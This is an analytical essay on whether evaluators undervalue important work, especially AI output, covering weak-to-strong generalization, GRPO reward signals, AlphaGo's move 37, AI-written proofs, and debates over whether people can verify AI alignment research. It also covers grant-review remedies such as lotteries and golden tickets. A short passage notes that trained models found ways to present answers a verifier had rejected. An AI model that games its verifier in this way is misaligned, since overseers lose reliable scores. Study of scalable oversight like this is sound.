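A model trained on a weaker evaluator's judgments can still outperform that evaluator, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, by Burns and colleagues in 2023. They trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones to study whether people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A GPT-4-level model with a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered a substantial part of the gap between the two.

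The result is important evidence that a system can learn from an evaluator without being limited to what the evaluator knows. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) suggests that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge, and the weak labels mainly prompt it to use that knowledge. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes another theory, in which the strong model surpasses its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes.

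Both explanations suggest that the pattern of mistakes matters. If a supervisor mislabels a random 30% of examples, the right label is still the most common one for every kind of example, so a student that learns the general pattern will do better than its supervisor. But if the supervisor labels 90% of unfamiliar correct solutions as wrong, a student that can tell which solutions are unfamiliar may learn that such solutions are wrong, unless its own knowledge outweighs the labels.

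Some models learn systematic mistakes readily. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the right answers in a training set with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Models varied in how well they tolerated the wrong answers, and a Llama model learned false answers to mathematics problems nearly as fast as true ones.

Later work has confirmed weak-to-strong generalization, but its size varies widely. Researchers usually report the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

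share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports these shares for three sets of questions with GPT-2 as the supervisor:

| Questions | Earlier method | New method |
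|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 61.0% | 64.8% |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 27.5% | 35.2% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | −10.8% | 14.9% |

The negative figure means the student did worse than its supervisor. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that this often happens with the basic method under distribution shift, when the data differ from what the models were trained on. Unfamiliar work is likely to involve such a shift, so the basic method may be least reliable where undervaluation is most likely.

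*Trust Functions* (2026) reports much better results from filtering the weak supervisor's labels. The researchers trained a program to predict which labels were correct, and gave the student only the labels it predicted were correct. On general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles, students did about as well as if they had learned from correct labels, and occasionally better.

These successes don't carry over directly to GRPO. A weak-to-strong student usually learns from labelled examples chosen by someone else, whereas a model in GRPO learns from its own outputs. If the model stops producing an unfamiliar method, the verifier can no longer reward that method.

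### From correct answers to important work

All of these experiments concern correctness, so applying their results to importance is an inference. The main argument for this inference is that GRPO uses only the scores, so it responds to a low score the same way whatever the reason for the score.

Suppose a judge rates eight correct pieces of research for importance on a ten-point scale. It gives seven of them a 7 and the most important one a 6, because it does not see that piece's main use. Under GRPO, the advantages are +0.38 for the seven and −2.65 for the most important one, although only one point separates them. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when scores are close together, as AI referees' scores often are. Some versions of GRPO leave out this division, which shrinks the advantages to +0.13 and −0.88 but keeps their signs.

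The inference could fail harmlessly. Egashira and colleagues' models found other ways to present answers that the verifier had rejected. Similarly, if a judge scores an important idea low because the text doesn't explain its use, training may teach the model to keep the idea and explain its use better. This works only if the model can explain why the idea matters and the judge rewards the explanation.

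The encouraging results from weak-to-strong training may also be harder to repeat for judgments of importance. A strong model may already be able to recognize a correct answer when its supervisor can't. It may also have learned of a use for an idea in a field that the judge has never studied, but it can't have learned of uses that nobody has discovered yet.

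## When AI outputs exceed what people can assess

Games provide the clearest cases in which experts undervalued an AI system's output and later had good evidence that it was right, because winning shows how strong a program is.

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional who had won 18 world titles. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, says the program learned first from thousands of expert games and then by playing against versions of itself.

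### Move 37

AlphaGo won the first game. On move 37 of the second, it played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it toward the edge of the board. Players normally make this move closer to the edge.

According to one viewer in *What was so great about Move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commentator Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, as if someone had entered the move wrongly. The viewer recalls commentators first suspecting a slip, then admitting that they did not understand the move, then calling it a known bad idea, and finally accepting it. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost five games to AlphaGo and then advised its developers, was also puzzled. But after about ten seconds, according to a report at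 cur.at, he saw how the move worked with the 18 black stones already on the board.

In a statement reprinted by History of Information, AlphaGo's developers estimated that a human player would have chosen the move about once in 10,000 times. They gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. Such low odds show that a move is unusual but not that it is good, since terrible moves are unusual too.

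AlphaGo won the second game and the match, 4–1. The score alone is limited evidence that AlphaGo was stronger than Lee, since it would have won at least four of the five games 19% of the time against an equal opponent. A later version then won all 60 games of a series against human players, which would almost never happen between equals. Together, the results established that the program was stronger than people, but not that move 37 was good, since Lee could have lost the second game for other reasons.

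Stronger programs have since evaluated move 37. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo plays one other exchange first and then the same move. KataGo's main developer says in the LessWrong discussion that a recent version gives the move a probability of about 25% before calculating any continuations. However, its estimate of who is winning hardly changes over the next few moves, and both players had other options that were about as good. Move 37 was a good move that experts first took for a mistake, but it wasn't the brilliant, game-winning move it is often said to be.

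People can still challenge KataGo. Lantz's *Go lives* describes a 2026 match in which the Korean champion Shin Jinseo beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, a head start worth roughly one extra move. According to KataGo's developer, professionals sometimes calculate better than the strongest programs in sharp tactical fights. But the programs are far better at comparing many reasonable moves by their long-term effects, and move 37 required this kind of judgment.

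The professionals soon corrected their misjudgment, partly because AlphaGo had already beaten Lee once, which gave them a reason to reconsider the move. If an unknown amateur had played it, commentators might well have kept calling it a mistake.

An explanation might not have helped them much. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone can explain the move in words, because choosing it depends on a feeling for how the resulting shapes will work over the next 50 to 100 moves. Professionals who now find such moves more natural probably developed that feeling by practising with programs.

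### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether top chess players could learn ideas discovered by the program AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never studied human games.

The researchers looked for concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes as it considers a position. They represented each concept as a direction in the space of these numbers. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from examples and it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They then made puzzles from positions that illustrated each concept.

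Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages imply these results:

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
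|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| **All** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 52 (46%)** |

If all the puzzles were equally hard and independent, chance would produce a change this large only a few percent of the time. But nobody attempted both sets of puzzles without studying in between, so the second set may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned only that AlphaZero tends to play surprising moves, which would help on puzzles about any concept.

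In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, and then retreated it to the same square. The detour seems pointless unless a player sees that the pawn's advance weakens the enemy king's defences enough, in one continuation, to justify giving up the queen several moves later. After studying the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever. Like the Boggle players who accepted the words they had missed, the grandmaster could recognise a good answer without having found it.

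The grandmasters recognized the merit of AlphaZero's moves less reliably when they couldn't see its calculations. In the final round, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players still trusted more familiar strategies. One player, for example, rejected a pawn advance because the opponent could keep extra material with a rook move, but AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there.

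Some of these rejections may have been sensible. AlphaZero rates moves as if both sides will play well, but a person with limited time and energy may do better with a slightly weaker move that is easier to follow up. Similarly, a research method may be worth little to people who can't use it.

### Famous problems come with their importance attached

Mathematics has no final score, but mathematicians almost immediately recognised the importance of several AI results in late 2026. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

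The proofs concern two similar formulas for turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each formula has about 2.4 quintillion terms. A shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand steps, and that number grows only moderately with the size of the table. The AI proofs show that no comparable shortcut using addition and multiplication exists for the permanent. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this was the field's most important result of the year so far.

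On 4 December, OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) explains that the papers construct spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

Both results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, but that takes far less work than checking the whole proof. Mathematicians already knew both questions mattered, because they had been trying to settle them for decades.

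A result needs both a famous problem and a Lean proof to win such quick recognition. Famous problems attract many faulty proofs, so experts often ignore a stranger's claimed solution, and a Lean proof gives them a reason to take it seriously. But Lean will also accept a proof that 1,000,001 is greater than 1,000,000, so a Lean proof doesn't show that a result is worth reading.

A correct lemma (a result that helps to prove others) or a new definition may not answer a famous question. Leslie Valiant defined the two classes of formulas in the VP ≠ VNP problem in 1979, which made it possible to ask the question that the AI proofs answered. A definition is not true or false, so a proof checker can only confirm that it makes formal sense. Its importance depends on the questions people later use it to ask. The results of late 2026 don't show whether mathematicians would recognise the importance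 of an AI-written definition as good as Valiant's.

A lemma can gain importance by helping to prove a famous theorem. In the 1970s, Endre Szemerédi proved a well-known conjecture about evenly spaced numbers with the help of a lemma about networks. Roughly, the lemma is that any large network can be divided into a limited number of parts so that the links between most pairs of parts look random. Its role in the proof gave people a reason to study it from the start, and it became a basic tool in several fields. If an AI system had listed the same lemma among 10,000 other correct ones, a mathematician who spent half an hour on each would have needed about two and a half working years to read the list.

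Even an answer to a known question can go unnoticed. In October 2025, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to find published solutions to several of Paul Erdős's problems that the website *Erdős Problems* still listed as open. They knew what to look for because the problems were listed. This kind of search would miss a useful lemma that matches no listed problem, although an AI system might still identify it as a way to shorten a proof in another field.

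Experts can also agree that a result is important but disagree about what it will lead to. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. After the AI results of late November, Aaronson wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP felt close for the first time. Fortnow sees no good approach and does not expect a proof within his lifetime (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). A proof checker cannot determine how much the new results contribute to such a proof.

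### Research tasks that are hard to score

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the measured acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check whether an answer is correct. It also notes that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sees a similar divide. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that on METR's original tasks, the length of task the best models could complete, measured by how long people took, doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at judgment than at coding.

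METR also gave models research tasks that require more judgment, two of which Newsroom America describes. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The same article says that newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar may be lower than actual usefulness, or the two statements may refer to different sets of models. Either way, the staff rated newer models higher, so they were not dismissing all AI-written work.

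The models may have scored low because they are worse at this work, since reinforcement learning is hard to use when success is vague or takes years to confirm. Or they may have designed some good tests whose purpose the staff did not see. The first explanation is more likely for most of the designs, since METR's researchers know what tests they need and use such tests themselves. To look for exceptions, they could build some of the rejected designs, chosen at random, and see whether any revealed something useful about AI systems.

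The philosophy task has a different problem. METR's (2026) pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had already rated. If models are scored against such ratings, the result is good evidence that they don't yet match careful human judgment of arguments. But it can't show whether they ever exceed that judgment, and the same is true when AI referees are compared with human ones.

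### When reviewers are too generous to AI ideas

Reviewers can also overrate AI-generated research. Chenglei Si and colleagues had specialists in language processing compare research ideas from a language model with ideas from other specialists, and the reviewers found the AI ideas more novel. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested how such ideas turned out.

Forty-three researchers were each randomly assigned an idea from a person or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper about the results. Other specialists reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Compared with ratings given before the ideas were carried out, scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. The AI ideas lost their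 earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the human ideas did better just because more capable researchers carried them out. Most likely, the AI proposals sounded better than they were, and reviewers could not see the weaknesses until someone tried the ideas. This fits the medical school experiment, in which evaluators who knew less about a subject gave higher scores.

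The study is better evidence about whether ideas work than about how important they are. After 100 hours, a researcher can often tell whether a method beats the existing ones, but it may take years of further work to show that an idea is important. Reviewers may also mark down a good idea because the first attempt to use it was clumsy. Even so, the study contradicts the claim that people automatically undervalue what AI systems produce.

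Overrated AI ideas can also take funding from human ideas that reviewers scored fairly, as proposals with generous reviewers can in a grant competition.

### Is judging research easier than doing it?

If people can reliably judge work that they could never produce, they can supervise AI systems that are better researchers than they are. Writers on AI safety disagree about how far people can judge such work. They mostly debate whether people could safely leave alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend) to AI systems. The arguments look quite different when applied to the importance of work instead of its correctness.

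In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputes Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that people could not check an AI system's contributions to alignment. Christiano argues that this claim doesn't match practical experience in research and development, where checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field.

Formal proofs strongly support him on correctness, since a simple program can check a proof that took people decades to find. On importance, much of the experience he appeals to comes from people who have already used a new method or product. A programmer who has worked with a better tool for a month can tell that it is better. An editor or a reward model has to judge work before anyone has used it, and the records of journals and conferences show that such early judgments are often poor.

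Those records don't refute Christiano, because his claim compares judging work with producing it. Most referees could not have written the best papers they reviewed, so judging those papers may well have been easier for them. But someone can be better at judging work than at producing it and still judge too inaccurately for the task.

Suppose an AI system produces 100 ideas whose importance follows a normal distribution, and a judge's ratings have a 0.16 correlation with importance, the same correlation that NeurIPS referees' impact ratings had with later citations. The most important idea will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average in importance, but the idea the judge rates highest will be only about 0.4 above average.

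| Ideas produced | Most important idea | Idea the judge rates highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

(All values are in standard deviations.)

The judge still does better than a random choice, and more ideas help a little. But as the system produces more ideas, the gap between its best idea and the judge's pick widens. A real judge could reread the top candidates or run small experiments on them, which would raise the correlation but take time.

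John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) against the general principle that checking a solution is easier than finding one. People often infer this principle from puzzles such as solving equations or guessing passwords. Wentworth points out that these examples come from the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they are weak evidence about other problems.

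He gives a counterexample from computer science. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that counts down from ten, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

This refutes a universal rule about correctness, but it matters less in practice because the evaluator can change the task. A customer can require programmers to prove that their programs stop, and can reject any program that comes without a proof. The customer will then reject some good programs, and strict verifiers produce the same kind of false negative.

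Wentworth's argument is stronger when applied to judgments of importance, though his example doesn't mention importance. The chemists who developed the 1958 method for making graphite oxide couldn't have known how important it would become, so no judge could have asked them for proof of its importance. Wentworth's point about biased examples also applies to the mathematical results from late 2026. They show how well people can evaluate AI research when evaluation should be easiest, because people have already agreed on the question and a program can check the answer.

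Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that how hard research is to evaluate depends on its kind. Some research tries to improve a number that is easy to measure, such as a program's speed. Ordinary experimental science relies more on researchers' judgment, but experiments can still correct that judgment. Carlsmith considers conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of how AI systems might behave in new situations, the hardest to evaluate because measurements and experiments help least with it.

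This account is more useful than either general claim, and it fits METR's experience with arguments and test design. But the difficulty of judging importance does not follow exactly the same order. When researchers try to improve a number, someone has already decided that the number matters, as mathematicians had with the Poincaré conjecture. An experiment can be easy to repeat while its importance stays unclear for decades. A conceptual argument may be impossible to settle even though everyone can see that the answer matters a great deal.

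Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating an output directly and evaluating the process that produced it. If people can't tell whether an AI system's argument is right, they can examine how developers trained the system and how reliable it has been on questions with known answers. Chess and Go players often accept a program's strange move because the program has won so many games.

People could come to trust a system's judgments of importance in the same way. But a game of Go ends within hours, while a prediction about which lemmas mathematicians will need may take decades to test. Forecasts of what researchers will use next year would give faster feedback, but would favour work that people already know how to use.

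## Ways to reduce undervaluation, and what each costs

Recovering undervalued work requires finding a few important items among many that deserved their low marks. Suppose 10 of 10,000 low-rated items are important, and a second review correctly flags 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 8 important items and about 500 others, so only about 1.6% of the flagged items are important.

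That share is 16 times higher than among the low-rated items as a whole, but someone still has to check 508 items. Let c be the cost of the second look per item, d the cost of properly checking a flagged item, and v the average value of recovering an important one. Assuming the final check makes no mistakes, the search is worth doing if

8v > 10,000c + 508d

If an AI system takes the second look for $1 per item and an expert does the final check for $500, the search costs $264,000, or $33,000 for each important item found. Small changes in the assumptions have large effects:

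| Change to the example | Important items among those flagged | Cost per important item |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 of 508 | $33,000 |
| The second look catches all 10 | 10 of 510 | $26,500 |
| It wrongly flags 1% instead of 5% | 8 of 108 | $8,000 |
| 100 of the 10,000 items are important | 80 of 575 | $3,700 |

Reducing false alarms saves much more money than catching the last two important items. The search makes the most sense where important work is likely to be common, such as among proposals that reviewers nearly accepted. If a funder skipped the final check and gave every flagged proposal $50,000, it would spend over $3 million for each important proposal it funded.

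The 80% figure depends on the second evaluator knowing something the first did not. An evaluator with the same gaps in knowledge will miss the same items, but the search will take almost as much effort.

A second evaluation can also come too early to help. Works in Progress describes how Osamu Shimomura's team reported a glowing jellyfish protein in 1962. Shimomura later said he had known of no use for it, and a second evaluation in 1970 would probably have found none either. Thirty years after the report, once other researchers had cloned its gene, Martin Chalfie used the protein to mark processes inside living organisms, and it is now a routine tool in biology.

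### Why not just give unusual work higher marks?

Raising the score of every unusual item would take less work than checking each one, but it would also raise the scores of many unimportant items. For example, if 1,000 of the 10,000 low-rated items are unusual, including 5 of the 10 important ones, this would raise the scores of 5 important items and 995 unimportant ones.

A bonus for improbability does even more harm in training, because an AI model learns to produce whatever earns the bonus. Suppose a conventional answer has an average log-probability of −1 per token and an insightful, unfamiliar one has −2. A bonus of one point for each unit of improbability gives the insightful answer a one-point advantage. But words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 60,000 have an average log-probability of about −11 or lower, so nonsense beats the conventional answer by at least ten points.

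Developers can get a model to offer more unusual answers without changing how anyone scores them. In Verbalized Sampling, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several answers and the probability of each. This required no retraining and made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times more diverse than ordinary prompting did. The evaluator sees more unfamiliar work, but can still undervalue it.

### Evaluators with the right expertise

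Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, studied 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. They measured each evaluator's expertise by how closely the proposal's title and summary resembled the evaluator's own publications. They compared the evaluators' scores with the publications, citations and online attention that funded projects produced over at least five years.

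Only the scores of evaluators who knew the proposal's subject predicted these outcomes well. Evaluators who had published in Science or Nature had more influence on decisions, but their scores were no more predictive than other evaluators'. A funder worried about missing important work should therefore choose evaluators for their knowledge of the subject rather than their fame.

The experts were accurate when they gave poor scores but made large errors when they gave very good ones, which suggests they overrated some proposals in their own area. At the medical school, by contrast, the closest experts gave the lowest scores. The Danish evaluators were not randomly assigned, and researchers could observe outcomes only for funded projects, so they had to correct for this statistically. The two studies' results may also differ because one competition hid applicants' identities.

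The NASA experiment suggests that mixing experts from several fields can help when a proposal's benefit lies outside its own field. This takes up experts' time, and an editor or funder still has to decide whom to believe when the experts disagree.

### Letting one reviewer overrule the panel

A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Villum Foundation, a Danish funder, has used such a rule since 2017. According to its *Villum Experiment selection process*, three members of an international panel rate each anonymous application, and each reviewer can cast one "decisive vote". The foundation tries to fund every application that receives a decisive vote. Its *Villum Experiment 2025* explains that panels seeking consensus may exclude potential breakthroughs that at first seem unripe, risky or naive.

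A golden ticket addresses cases where one reviewer sees merit that the others miss, though a lone supporter may be wrong. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites Swiss data in which 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line.

Wang tested this with 10,625 papers that ICLR, the machine-learning conference, had rejected. Each rule chose the same number of extra papers to accept:

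- **Minority support** chose papers whose highest score was far above the second highest, after adjustment for the average score and the number of reviewers.
- **Panel mean** chose the rejected papers with the highest average scores.
- **Score variance** chose the papers on which reviewers disagreed most, in either direction.
- **Lottery** chose at random from all the rejected papers.

When extra places equaled 10% of the papers accepted that year, papers chosen by panel mean ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those chosen by minority support (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Minority support did about as well as the lottery. A conference with a few more places would apparently do better to give them to the papers with the next-highest mean scores.

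This is the best available test of the idea behind golden tickets, but it has important limits. A reviewer's decision to use their only ticket may reflect a stronger conviction than a large gap between scores does. Average citation percentiles also barely reflect a rare major success. If one rule selects 20 papers at the 50th percentile, and another selects 19 at the 40th and one at the very top, the second rule averages only 43 even though its selection includes the landmark paper. The main results also use citations after two years, when novel papers tend to be behind.

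Evidence on reviewer disagreement in general is mixed. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (2018) did not find that disagreement predicted higher citations among 227 funded applications. It excluded rejected applications, which would include most of those that only one reviewer supported. Wang cites another study of ICLR that found a link between disagreement and citations, including among rejected papers. In Wang's own test, choosing by disagreement did better than choosing by minority support, but not clearly better than the lottery.

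Scientists seem willing to risk funding proposals that reviewers disagree about. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, showed biomedical researchers real project summaries with made-up sets of reviewers' scores and asked which projects to fund. On average, they would accept a mean score 0.1 points lower on a nine-point scale if the variance of the scores was one unit higher. Researchers closest to a project's subject liked disagreement most. Following their preferences would change about 10% of marginal funding decisions. But the study doesn't show whether the projects scientists prefer turn out better.

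Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, describes a dilemma about when reviewers should use their tickets. A reviewer who uses one before the panel's discussion may waste it on a proposal that the panel would have funded anyway. Waiting until after the discussion can prevent this, but the reviewer may then lose the courage to back a proposal that everyone else disliked. Tickets also allow personal favouritism. A funder would need many years to measure their effect because so few proposals depend on them.

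Testimony from grant winners can't fill this gap. Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions* describes interviews with 24 Villum grantees, who saw mainstream funding as conservative. Applicants rejected under both systems might describe them differently.

### Funding by lottery

If all evaluators undervalue the same kind of work, a lottery can give that work a chance that another round of review would not. Most funders that use lotteries first remove proposals they consider weak.

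Walsweer's *Give Chance a Chance* describes the first such round at the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, in 2017. Staff reduced 594 applications to 119. A jury rejected 34 of these and chose 17 of the rest to fund, including one that a single member forced through with a "wild card". The foundation then put all 85 acceptable applications, including the jury's choices, into a drum and drew 17. The jury had already chosen five of those, so the foundation funded 29 in total.

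An acceptable application that the jury overlooked therefore had a 20% chance of being selected instead of none. But the lottery did not include the 80% of applications that staff had already removed. If staff or reviewers fail to see a proposal's importance and reject it at this stage, it never reaches the draw.

The foundation later compared the projects chosen by the jury with those drawn by lot. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) says the groups also had similar patents and career effects. The jury's final choice therefore seems to have added little to its earlier decision about which applications were acceptable.

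The comparison can't rule out a moderate difference, though. The first lottery round selected only 12 projects that the jury had not also chosen. If the foundation's three other planned rounds were similar, the study had about 50 such projects and could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. A publication is also a very weak sign of a project's importance.

Women's share of the grants rose from one in six to one in four after the lottery began. Knoke links this partly to the larger number of women among early-career researchers. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has also awarded small grants by lottery since 2022. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports more varied award holders and about 70% more applications. About 60% of applications pass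 the quality threshold. The academy did not yet have enough data on the resulting research. If its budget stays the same, each applicant will have a smaller chance of a grant as applications increase.

The most detailed evidence comes from Austria, where the 1000 Ideas programme combines anonymous review with a lottery. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) found that citations varied more among the programme's projects than among ordinary grants, but found no systematic difference in short-term citations overall. About a fifth of grantees said their project had failed in some way. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* reports that researchers whose original plans failed could often still publish new methods or unexpected findings.

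A fair draw gives every entry the same chance, so a lottery can remove a penalty for novelty but cannot reward novelty. The evaluation also claims, however, that the lottery favoured applicants with more novel past work. A one-standard-deviation increase in one measure of novelty was associated with a 10.5-point higher chance of funding among applications in the lottery, and a 2-point lower chance among those outside it. The 10.5-point increase presumably comes from chance or from differences between the groups of applications compared.

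Lotteries also make funding decisions seem less legitimate to some applicants. About half of the unfunded Austrian applicants thought a lottery increased the risk of selecting poor projects, though 57% still accepted its use in this programme. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) plans to continue the programme and keep a lottery as an option.

Whether a lottery reduces the quality of funded work depends on how well the scores it replaces predict quality. In Wang's data, selecting among rejected papers by average score worked better than selecting by lottery. However, that lottery included every rejected paper, whereas funders usually draw only from proposals that reviewers consider good enough. When reviewers can't reliably rank those proposals, a lottery sacrifices little quality and prevents the same kind of proposal from being rejected every time.

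### Finding an answer that only a minority knows

Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the "surprisingly popular" method in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

One of their examples is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known, so most people answer yes. Suppose 65% answer yes. These people find the answer obvious and predict that 90% of people will agree. The other 35% know the capital is Harrisburg but realise that many people don't, so they predict that 75% will answer yes.

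| Answer | Actual votes | Average prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 85% | −20 points |
| No | 35% | 15% | +20 points |

"No" is more popular than predicted, so the method chooses it.

To see why this works, suppose everyone knows that 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 65% would if it were not. Each person is unsure which is true, so they predict a yes vote between 65% and 95%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual yes vote is 65%, below almost everyone's prediction. If it were the capital, the yes vote would be 95%, and "yes" would be surprisingly popular.

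Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The questions about art prices are the closest to judgments of importance, but the artworks already had prices when people guessed them.

A journal editor could ask each reviewer whether a paper is important and what share of reviewers will say it is. If 30% call it important when the average prediction was 10%, the editor should look again. But three reviewers are too few to estimate these percentages, and the method can't help if none of them sees the paper's importance. It can also promote a false theory if, for example, 10% of reviewers believe it but their colleagues expect only 3% to. So a surprisingly high percentage justifies a second look but doesn't show that the paper is important.

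### Rewarding work when people use it

Funders could also wait and reward work after it proves useful. This avoids having to predict importance, but researchers need money before they do the work. For some results, such as those that are rarely cited for decades, the reward would come too late to help their authors.

Citations also miss some kinds of use. Works in Progress points out that Karl Pearson's 1901 paper introduced principal components analysis, a method for summarising data with many variables. Researchers used the method throughout the twentieth century, but citations to the paper surged only around 2002, so a prize based on citations would have missed decades of use.

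AI developers could shorten the wait in some fields. For example, a system that proves theorems could store thousands of its own lemmas and reward those that later shorten other proofs, which could reveal useful results that no judge had noticed. But the reward would cover only problems that the system attempts, so a lemma that helps only in other fields would still get no reward.

### Training a model to predict impact

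Developers can also train a model to predict later use. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the two titles and abstracts.

Training raised the accuracy of the researchers' best model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a much more general OpenAI model. A prediction counted only if the model chose the same paper when the researchers swapped the papers' order. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after its training period. Training on computer science papers alone also improved predictions in other fields, and the gains remained when the researchers compared papers on similar topics or from the same scientist.

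Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge as a reward model to train another model to propose research ideas. Three other AI models picked the trained model's ideas over those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, and such judgments can be misleading. In the earlier experiment with 43 researchers, AI ideas lost their advantage when people tried them.

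The judge can predict citations, but it may also undervalue papers that are neglected at first. Tong and colleagues define impact as all the citations a paper will ever receive, but they can train only on the citations it has received so far. Papers from 2025 had at most a year or two to be cited. Novel papers are less likely than others to be highly cited in that time, so a model that predicts early counts well should learn to give them lower scores if it can recognise them.

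Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations can miss papers whose influence comes late, and suggest modelling how citations change over time. Including older papers in the training data reduces this problem because they have had longer to gather citations.

Although it was trained only on citations, the judge also picked the paper with the better review scores 88.5% of the time in a set of ICLR papers. This shows that it learned something broader than citation counts, but that may include preferences that reviewers and citing authors share.

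Developers could test whether a model has learned only what becomes popular quickly by using pairs of papers in which one had more citations after two years and the other had more after fifteen. A model that had learned only this would choose the second paper less than half the time. Developers could also train on fifteen-year citation counts, but the model would then learn from research at least fifteen years old and might miss what matters in newer fields.

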